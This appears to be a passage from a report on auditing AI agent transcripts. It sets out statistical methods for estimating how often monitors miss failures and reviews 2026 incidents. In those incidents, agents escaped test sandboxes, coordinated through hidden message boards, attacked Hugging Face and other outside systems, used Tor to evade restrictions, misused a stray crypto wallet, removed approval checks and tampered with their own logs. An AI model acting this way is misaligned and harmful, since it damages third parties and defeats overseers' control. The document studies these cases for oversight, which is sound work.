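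This is stratified sampling with the monitor's verdict as the stratum. Let *F* and *U* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, *n* the number read in each group and *c* the number of confirmed failures. Then

estimated failures = *F* × *c*_F/*n*_F + *U* × *c*_U/*n*_U

which gives 5,000 × 100/500 + 95,000 × 0/1,000 = 1,000. Over many repetitions, the margin of error would be about 260, half that of a simple random sample of the same size. A random sample would need more than 6,000 reads to match it. The split is also close to the best one for this purpose, since Neyman allocation would assign about 590 reads to the flagged transcripts.

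### What 1,000 clean reads leave open

A team that reads 1,000 unflagged transcripts has a 35% chance of finding no deletions even though the monitor missed 100. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with a prevalence of up to 0.3% among the unflagged transcripts, or about 285 missed deletions. The team therefore can't rule out that the monitor caught only 1,000 of 1,285 deletions, a detection rate of 78%.

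To guarantee a detection rate of 95%, the team has to show that the monitor missed at most 53 failures. To do that, they would have to read about 5,400 unflagged transcripts and find no failures, which would take about 2,700 hours.

These figures leave out the uncertainty in the first estimate. Confirming 100 of 500 flagged transcripts is consistent with 825 to 1,175 real failures among the 5,000 flags. At the low end, with the same 285 possible misses, the detection rate would be 74%.

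If reviewers had found one deletion in the 1,000 unflagged transcripts they read, the estimated number of missed failures would have been 95, and the true number could have been as high as 450. The lower limit on the detection rate would then have been 69%. A team should therefore set the number of reads in advance, and not stop as soon as it has read 1,000 transcripts without finding a deletion.

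Readers' mistakes can also change the limit. If they overlook the same share of failures in both groups, the errors cancel out and the limit remains 78%. But readers probably do better on flagged transcripts, where failures are more common and the monitor's explanation points to a passage. If they recognise 90% of failures in flagged transcripts and 60% in unflagged ones, the limit drops to 70%.

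One remedy is to shuffle the flagged and unflagged transcripts together and hide the monitor's verdict. Dubois and colleagues recommend keeping labellers blind to the monitor's output. Shuffling also makes failures less rare for the reader, since they appear in about 7% of the mixed pile but only about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts. However, readers need more time because they can't see which passage the monitor flagged.

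The team could save effort by reading mainly the unflagged transcripts that scored just below the threshold. This is a sensible way to find some missed failures, but it hardly improves the guarantee, because the many transcripts with the lowest scores could still contain failures. It also helps little with monitors like METR's, which gave almost every transcript either the lowest or the highest score.

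There is no agreed number of transcripts for validating a monitor. Dubois and colleagues used a quarter of their dataset and list the right sample size as an open question. A finding of no failures is hard to interpret without the sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that evaluators who find nothing should always report how many trials they ran, what they counted as one trial and how strongly related trials were correlated.

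Checking unflagged transcripts works poorly for very rare failures. If only ten of the 5,000 flagged transcripts were real failures, reading 1,000 unflagged ones and finding no failures would show only that the detection rate is at least 3%. To show that it is at least 95%, the team would have to rule out even one missed failure, and doing so with 95% confidence would mean reading 95% of the unflagged transcripts.

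### Correcting a monitor's count

Sometimes a team already has human labels from an earlier test of the monitor and wants to use them to correct its count. If the monitor catches a share *d* of failures and wrongly flags a share *a* of harmless transcripts, then at a prevalence of *p* it flags a share *f* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*a* of everything. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

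*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

In the example, *f* is 5%, *d* is 91% and *a* is 4.04%, so *p* is 1.1%, as it should be. But *p* is very sensitive to *a*. If the false positive rate measured in the earlier test had been 3.5%, the corrected prevalence would be 1.7%, and if it had been 5%, the corrected prevalence would be zero.

The correction assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same in the earlier test and in the new collection. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that failures can still be more common in one set than in the other. A team can therefore measure *d* on a test set in which half the transcripts contain a failure and apply it to a collection in which 1% do. But if the team measures *d* on blatant failures and applies it to subtle ones, the monitor will catch fewer failures than the team assumed, and the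 corrected count will be too low.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers, after a language model had judged whether the comments in each pair made similar points. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates carried over to such pairs, which they call plausible but untested. They estimated the false positive rate from three errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. That much uncertainty would make a correction useless for failures that occur in 1% of transcripts.

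A monitor's error rates can also change with the model under review. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on multiple-choice questions and used two others to judge their answers. The judges were much worse at assessing one model's biology answers than the other's. When Fiedler corrected the comparison using a single set of error rates for both models, the result favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. A team that switches to a new agent should therefore measure its monitor's error rates again.

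The correction fails completely when a weak monitor flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer-facing agents and reported no defects in one dataset. With *f* at zero, the formula can't give a positive prevalence, so only human reading could show how common the defects were.

Prediction-powered inference is a newer method, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) traces to a 2023 article in *Science* by Angelopoulos and colleagues. People read a random sample of the same collection and compare their labels with the monitor's. The team then adds the average difference to the monitor's overall rate:

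*p* = (share flagged in the whole collection) + (average of human label − monitor label in the sample)

A label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the monitor flags 75 transcripts in a random sample of 1,500. Of those flags, 60 are false alarms, and the monitor misses one deletion. The estimate is 5% − 60/1,500 + 1/1,500, or about 1.07%.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate error rates, but the monitor must disagree with human reviewers in the same way in the sample as in the full collection. Random selection ensures this, while reusing an old labelled set usually doesn't, because teams tend to fill such sets with failures. When Lee and colleagues simulated a labelled set with a different failure rate from the new data, prediction-powered inference gave biased results, but the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.

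A refinement called PPI++ gives the monitor less weight when its verdicts are less informative. Fiedler writes it as

*p* = (failure rate people found in the sample) + λ × (share flagged in the collection − share flagged in the sample)

where λ is a number chosen to make the result as precise as possible. In the example it is about 0.2. If the sample happens to contain 90 flagged transcripts when the collection's flag rate would imply 75, the formula lowers the estimate slightly.

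Here is how precisely the team could estimate the 1,100 deletions by spending its 1,500 reads in different ways:

| Use of the 1,500 reads | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Random sample, human findings only | ±530 |
| Long runs oversampled, with weights | ±460 |
| Random sample to measure error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1,150 |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | ±1,000 |
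| Random sample, PPI++ | ±480 |
| 500 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts | ±260 |

Two of the corrections do worse than using human labels alone. The monitor raises about four false alarms for every real failure it catches, so a small error in the estimated number of false alarms causes a large error in the estimated number of real failures. According to a formula from Lee and colleagues, a monitor would have to classify roughly 99% of failures and 99% of harmless transcripts correctly before the Rogan-Gladen correction beat human labels alone at this prevalence. About 85% would be enough for a behaviour that occurs in half of all transcripts.

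The monitor is most useful here for deciding which transcripts people read. These methods all treat the human labels as correct, so none can remove the readers' errors.

### Two searches of the same collection

A team can also estimate what it has missed by searching twice. If one search finds *A* failures, a second finds *B*, and *C* appear in both, then

estimated failures = *A* × *B*/*C*

This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists developed it to count animals. The second search tests the first. If the second search finds 800 failures, and the first had already found 727 of them, the first search seems to catch about 91% of failures. If the first search found 1,000 failures, the estimated total is 1,100, and both searches missed an estimated 27.

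The estimate depends on the searches being independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines independence as one searcher finding an item without changing the probability that the other finds it. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* adds that every case should have the same chance of being found. Agent failures are unlikely to meet this condition, because both searches will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones.

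Suppose the collection also contains 300 deletions that neither search can recognise, perhaps because the agents hid them inside long scripts. The three counts and the estimate of 1,100 stay the same, but the true number is now 1,400. Deletions that neither search can recognise therefore make both searches look more thorough than they are, and reviewers can't detect this from the counts.

For *MASIF*, two people audited 45 runs and found an average of 13 extra failures each, with five in common. Chapman's formula, a version for small numbers, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, giving 14 × 14/6 − 1, or about 32 failures. Together the two auditors had found 21, so about 11 more probably remained, though that estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

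*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because you can't tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. A third source helps only if it differs from the other two. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) estimated how many of agents' actions were missing from all three of the incomplete records available, which were two activity logs and a different kind of source, a record of the environment's final state. In the main experiment, the 95% interval included the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, but in only 10 when the final-state record was left out.

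Theodoro also simulated logs that lost 20% more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The interval was barely wider than before, but it included the true number only 19% of the time. This is a reason for transcript reviewers to combine methods with different weaknesses, such as a language-model monitor and a comparison of files before and after each run. Using two monitors with similar prompts would probably reveal less, because they would agree more often.

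### Planting failures to measure detection

Planting failures avoids the main difficulty with rare events, because the team knows how many failures there are to find. The team can test the whole process by passing them through both the monitor and the human reviewers. If the team plants 59 failures and the process catches them all, the team can be 95% confident that the detection rate for failures of that kind is at least 95%. In the earlier example, the same assurance required reading 5,400 transcripts without finding a failure.

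The drawback of this saving is that the 59 planted transcripts contain only deletions that somebody thought to invent, and the 5,400 unflagged ones could contain real deletions of other kinds.

Planting failures correctly is also harder than it looks. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, altered records of trading agents and other tool-using agents to test whether language models could find the broken rules. In the first version of the test, a single change to some of the trading records broke two rules, but the answer key listed only one, so models were penalised for correctly reporting the second. In the new version, a record was included only if two separately written programs agreed on every rule it broke.

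The first version also told the auditors that there was exactly one defect or one altered record, which no reviewer of real transcripts would know. When Xue removed that hint and tested records with two defects, the auditors were usually less likely to report a given violation than when it was the only one. Tests with one failure per transcript may therefore overstate how well a monitor handles transcripts with more than one.

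The test should also include harmless copies. The model that most often found both planted defects also reported problems in 98 of 100 records that had none, so it would have looked like the better auditor if the test had counted only planted failures.

With human readers, the planted cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people on a commercial labelling platform looked for cancerous blood cells. Such cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of all the images people saw had known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had judged those correctly.

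When 20% of the images with known labels showed cancer, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When 50% showed cancer, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled images were the same. If a team often plants failures while testing its transcript reviewers and then stops, the detection rate it measured will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

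In a related experiment from the same research, where 10% of cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. When most readers miss a failure, a majority vote overrules those who noticed it. If three independent readers each catch 49% of failures, 87% of failures will be caught by at least one of them. It is therefore better to look more closely at a transcript whenever any reader flags it, although this produces more false alarms.

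### How Transluce estimated misbehaviour in real use

Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions, published for Transluce in August 2026, combines several of these steps. The team first read individual sessions and chose two behaviours to measure. One was overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission.

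A language model, Claude Fable, turned a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts into a detailed rubric, which people then edited. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case, an agent removed a project's approval requirement, added its unreviewed code and then restored the requirement. Skipping automatic checks on code that a person would still review did not count as severe.

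The team ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. It revised the rubrics several times. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the best argument that the behaviour was absent in each severe case before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 was the final judge.

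| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rates of about 2% therefore apply only to the public sessions. Pooling the two sources would give about 1% for each behaviour, but that figure would mostly reflect how many sessions each source supplied. This is a good reason to report strata separately.

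One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in the public data, possibly because that user's instructions contained many explicit review rules that agents could break. Many other sessions had no review requirement, so evasion was impossible in them. The 1.9% rate describes this collection well enough but is a weak basis for predicting the rate among other users.

The spot checks and the second model mainly guarded against false positives in severe cases, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, which is enough to improve a rubric but not to measure its detection rate. The judge found severe monitor evasion in about 95 public sessions. If people had read a random 300 of the other sessions and found no more cases, the judge could have missed up to 49, and its detection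 rate could have been as low as 66%. That check would have taken about 150 hours.

### Choosing a design

The selection rules are the best starting point for checking whether an evaluation worked. The team can first read the transcripts with the strangest scores, and it doesn't need to weight them because it isn't estimating a rate.

To find new kinds of failure, it makes more sense to read one or two runs from each of many tasks than to follow a monitor's flags, which reflect failures that somebody has already described. It also makes sense to add some transcripts chosen purely at random, in case the selection rules all miss the same failures.

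If a team has a reasonable monitor, a two-phase sample is usually the most efficient way to estimate how often a known failure occurs. Without a monitor, the team can oversample suspicious groups of transcripts and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

A team that needs to catch individual incidents gains little from reading transcripts at random, since 1,500 of them would be only 1.5% of the collection. It does better to read the transcripts the monitor flagged, starting with the highest scores. To find out how much the monitor misses, the team can read a random sample of unflagged transcripts if failures are fairly common. If failures are very rare, it needs to plant some and count how many the monitor misses.

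Most teams have more than one of these aims but only one group of readers. The same readers can serve every aim as long as the team records why each transcript was chosen and with what probability. A transcript picked because it looked strange can then help improve the definition of a failure without inflating the estimate of how often that failure happens.

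## How were the serious agent failures of 2026 found?

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. Their published accounts give dates for the failures and their discovery, and describe the checks running at the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents that should have had no access to the internet or to one another broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, which asks an agent to attack a piece of software through one particular flaw. In many of the test's tasks, this is impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised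 message board and about 700 that took part in the attack.

The message board was inside Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with software packages. Agents found that they could leave files there for others to read, and that they could make Artifactory contact the internet for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
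|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message in Artifactory |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic crashes Artifactory, and the security team opens an incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the board, and agents start a new one |
| July 11 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
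| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It cut the agents off on July 13, a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

People at OpenAI had seen part of the problem about six weeks before the attack. But the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance, and the tests resumed once Artifactory was working again. OpenAI later named poor escalation as one of the causes. A high detection rate is of little use if the people who notice failures can't reach someone who will act.

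OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. After the attack, OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about hacking. But by then OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so the result doesn't show how well they would detect a different kind of failure.

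Human readers might also have found the message board, because so many agents used it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. If there were 50,000, about 2.4% of them joined the board, and a random sample of 125 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of theirs. But at the annotators' pace, reading 125 transcripts of two million tokens each would take 270 to 430 hours, and the break-in came only three days after the first message on the new board. A sample taken in the first few hours would probably have missed the board, because it had only about 50 users then.

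Sampling from tasks that the models had never solved could have made the job manageable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. If the agents on the board were spread across tasks in the same way, about one in ten runs of the unsolved tasks led to the board. About 30 random transcripts from the unsolved tasks would then have been enough, and three or four people could have read them in three days. Wondering what agents do when a task is impossible would have been reason enough to choose this sample, even for reviewers who did not foresee a hacking campaign.

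OpenAI also found warning signs when it searched earlier transcripts from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Attempts to probe the training environment and to communicate without permission had become more common as training went on.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These rules address both the missing monitor and the slow escalation, but they depend on the alerts being precise enough for staff to take seriously.

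### Anthropic's search of old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own records. It used an AI agent to search 141,006 runs and had found three cases by July 24, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

One incident was the Claude Mythos 5 run that published harmful code on PyPI. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In the last incident, an unreleased research model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the system was real.

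The earliest of these attacks took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's automatic security checks had removed the harmful package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic didn't learn that its model had published the package until the July search.

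Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time. But it admitted in August that for most tests it had "only conducted automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the fact". It doesn't give the size of the sample. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six offending runs, and a 10% chance of including the Mythos 5 run. The reviews might also have missed an offending run that was in the sample, since one of Anthropic's later monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

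Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. Testing the connection before the runs would have revealed the mistake and could have prevented all three incidents without anyone reading a transcript. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes Gemini's break-ins to a similar problem, a testing partner's configuration error.

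Anthropic found its fourth incident partly because it had agreed to an outside review by METR. In August, before METR had read anything, staff assembling transcripts for the review came across the batch that their first search had missed. It included a run from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to abort its task, broke into systems belonging to outside organisations.

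Anthropic says it relied on an AI-led search in July because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The wider search of 481 million transcripts also covered records from training, tests unrelated to hacking, and the smaller agents that other agents delegate work to. Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million in which a first scan had found signs of internet access.

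The search was therefore better at finding attacks over the internet than at finding other failures. If an agent on an isolated machine deleted the only copy of some files, its transcript might contain no web address, and the first scan would discard it. The summer's searches also did not find a false tip that a Claude model sent to the police on July 18, which was not discovered until September 28.

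Anthropic also ran monitors over recent transcripts from its internal tests. The monitors found several configuration errors that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Such near misses reveal a weakness before an agent does serious harm.

### The UK AI Security Institute's alert

UK AISI discovered an incident in its own tests on July 28. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

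UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. On the morning of July 28, its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. The team running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Staff then examined all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading.

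The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, so UK AISI noticed them within about three days. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, so detecting them this quickly depended on the agent's choice of method. The same messages sent over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert.

People outside UK AISI helped prevent harm. The software project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it on an isolated system. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

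Random reading would have worked well here, because ten of the 122 runs, about 8%, contained a failure. A person who read 31 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one of the ten. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs by Mythos 5, so someone who suspected that model could have had the same chance by reading 11 of its transcripts. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, so its staff would probably have found the behaviour, but too late to stop the runs.

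The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The Hugging Face attack grew similarly, as agents joined a board that others had created. When failures spread like this, their prevalence can rise from almost nothing to several per cent within hours, so a clean sample from one day is weak evidence about the next.

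The models' developers learned of the incident after UK AISI did. Two of the 19 actions came from a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says UK AISI informed it on August 3, six days after the alert.

### What OpenAI found when it looked back

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used its newest monitors to check the reasoning, actions and final answers in its earlier records. It also set up a process for staff to report safety problems internally, and on September 16 it published six more cases, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

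A month later the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them dated from May or June, and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The four newest cases on the list all happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

In one of those four, a government website blocked a request from an internal model that was researching a question. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its chain of thought contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, so a reader could have found clear evidence. An automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect but did not consistently flag the behaviour, which shows why grading answers is a poor substitute for monitoring for harm.

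In another case, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and used the wallet to pay for something its task required. The model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI did not discover the payment until September.

A delay in discovering a failure can be separate from a delay in telling those affected. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September.

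Outsiders found one of OpenAI's largest incidents without access to any transcripts. Earlier in the year, its agents had used DSEwiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. They wrote roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), four researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, published their findings on September 4.

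OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It had stayed quiet about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The outsiders made the incident public, but OpenAI already knew about it. On September 9 they identified at least 12 more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

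Edit histories are useful because they don't depend on the developer's records or its willingness to share them. But the histories show only what agents do in public, and researchers may struggle to prove which company's agents were responsible.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The most detailed outside investigation was of the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They knew what the agents had attacked, so their job was to find out how the attack had developed, what the agents had been thinking and whether they had tried to hide it.

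On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face, so they were a poor basis for judging how widespread the behaviour was. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

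To check whether their collection was missing important agents, they chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the runs that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 was large enough because they were estimating a large share of the messages, not looking for a rare event.

The three investigators could not have read every transcript themselves. Working eight hours a day for six days, they would have had 144 hours, enough at the annotators' pace to read 40 to 70 transcripts of two million tokens each, or 3% to 5% of the collection. Instead, they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts. The AI analysts often managed large teams of other agents and picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read.

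Wijk and colleagues found many mistakes in this work, some only after a long time. One AI analyst left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgement were harder to spot. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

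The investigators also had to consider whether the analysts might deceive them, because the analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no specific lies but weren't confident they would have recognised one. Using a different model for the analysis might have reduced this risk, though that model could still have shared some of the same blind spots.

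Spot checks normally show how far to trust an analyst, but spot-checking the AI analysts was slow and difficult. The attacking agents wrote in a dense private shorthand, and their messages often made sense only to someone who had followed the surrounding conversation. The AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages, which were also hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. Checking a single sentence could therefore mean reading a long stretch of both the analysis and the original transcript.

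As a result, the investigators accepted many findings they couldn't check fully. Better instructions improved the analysts' work somewhat, but the investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI. Fully checking a random sample of the analysts' claims could have provided an error rate, but at several hours per claim, even 50 checks might have taken more time than the three people had.

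### What investigators can ask to see

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered June 26 to July 13, which excluded both the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers too.

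METR had already published a list of questions that an investigation of this kind should answer. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen during training. Estimating how many similar failures remain undiscovered would require an answer to the first question, which three outsiders with transcripts from a single incident couldn't provide.

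Anthropic later offered METR broader access for its investigation of the four Claude incidents. The agreement includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two organisations can extend it. METR can use the transcripts from other periods to look for failures that Anthropic hasn't already identified, and the extra time should allow people to check more of the analysis themselves.

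### How long the failures went unnoticed

The delay in each case depended heavily on what brought it to light:

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Delay | Means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August | About 7 months | Anthropic searched a batch it had missed, while preparing for METR's review |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | April (earliest) | July 24 | Up to about 3 months | AI search of old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
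| OpenAI agents' message board | May 12 | Late May | About 2 weeks | An internal team saw it, but the warning didn't reach the right people |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | 2–3 months | OpenAI's review of past activity |
| Hugging Face attack | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days | A security alert at OpenAI on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's own disclosure |
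| UK AISI incident | July 25 | July 28 | About 3 days | Security alert about Tor traffic |

Security alerts revealed failures fastest, but both alerts came from general monitoring of computer systems and depended on the agents doing something conspicuous. Searches of old transcripts found less conspicuous incidents, but only months after they happened, and Anthropic began its search because another company had disclosed a similar problem.

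No incident in the table was found by routinely reading randomly chosen transcripts. This isn't strong evidence against the practice, because none of the accounts describes anyone doing it for the runs involved. Nor are the incidents strong evidence against automated monitors, since OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to these tests and Anthropic had reviewed only a sample. In most of these cases, the main problem was that nobody had arranged for a person or a monitor to examine the transcripts in time.

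The table contains only failures that somebody found, so it can't show what share of all failures each method catches. It also overrepresents failures that can be noticed from outside. Every incident involved agents communicating or acting outside the limits of their test environment, which left traces in security systems, on public websites or with the victims. An agent that deletes files on an isolated machine leaves no such traces and gives nobody outside a reason to complain.

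The delays are probably too short as well, because recent failures have had less time to be found. By early December, a failure from January could have been found at any point in almost eleven months, and one from October in about two. OpenAI's list includes a case from October 6, made public within ten days, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI's wider monitoring may have sped up the discovery. But a list from mid-October can only include October failures that were found quickly, and a failure from the same week that takes seven months to notice won't appear until May 2027.

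## What can a complete and careful reading still miss?

A team that had read every transcript from these incidents in full and noticed everything on the page could still have missed or misjudged failures. A transcript can be incomplete or false, an agent can give misleading reasons, some failures look like honest mistakes, and others emerge only across many runs.

### Gaps and alterations in the record

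When Wijk and colleagues traced 100 random messages from the agents' board, they also measured how much their transcripts left out. For 93 messages, an AI analyst found the exact action that posted the message. It attributed each of six others to an agent in the collection without finding the action, and it couldn't trace the last one. Nearly all the agents were in the collection, but the investigators estimated that the transcripts held only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

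Some transcripts ended while the agent was still working. Others were missing a stretch of activity because the agent's container, the closed software environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that period. One agent later found messages on the board that it had written but didn't remember sending, and a person who read only its transcript would not have seen it send them either.

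An agent can also start a program that keeps running on its own. One of the 100 messages came from such a program, about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript cut off. The transcript contained the command that started the program, but not what the program did later.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (about 7%) were also false in places because agents had tampered with the record of their own actions. The tampering Wijk and colleagues saw was limited to small, obvious tests. They looked for more serious cases and found none, but they acknowledge that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

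A second record can solve this problem where more careful reading can't. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. If the network and the operating system keep their own logs where the agent can't reach them, a program can compare those logs with the transcript. Suppose a transcript contains 40 connections to outside systems and the network log for the same run contains 43. The three extra connections might come from a background program, a gap in the transcript or a false entry. The comparison doesn't show which, but it gives an investigator three specific connections to check, and running it on every transcript costs very little.

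Separate records already helped in the Hugging Face case. Agents edited log files inside their own containers, but the investigators read transcripts that a different system had produced, so the edits did not affect the transcripts.

The second record needs protection too. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

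System documentation can also change how a reviewer judges an agent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around the model doesn't pass on all the error messages. A reviewer who assumed the agent had seen every message would call it careless.

### When the agent's reasons mislead the reader

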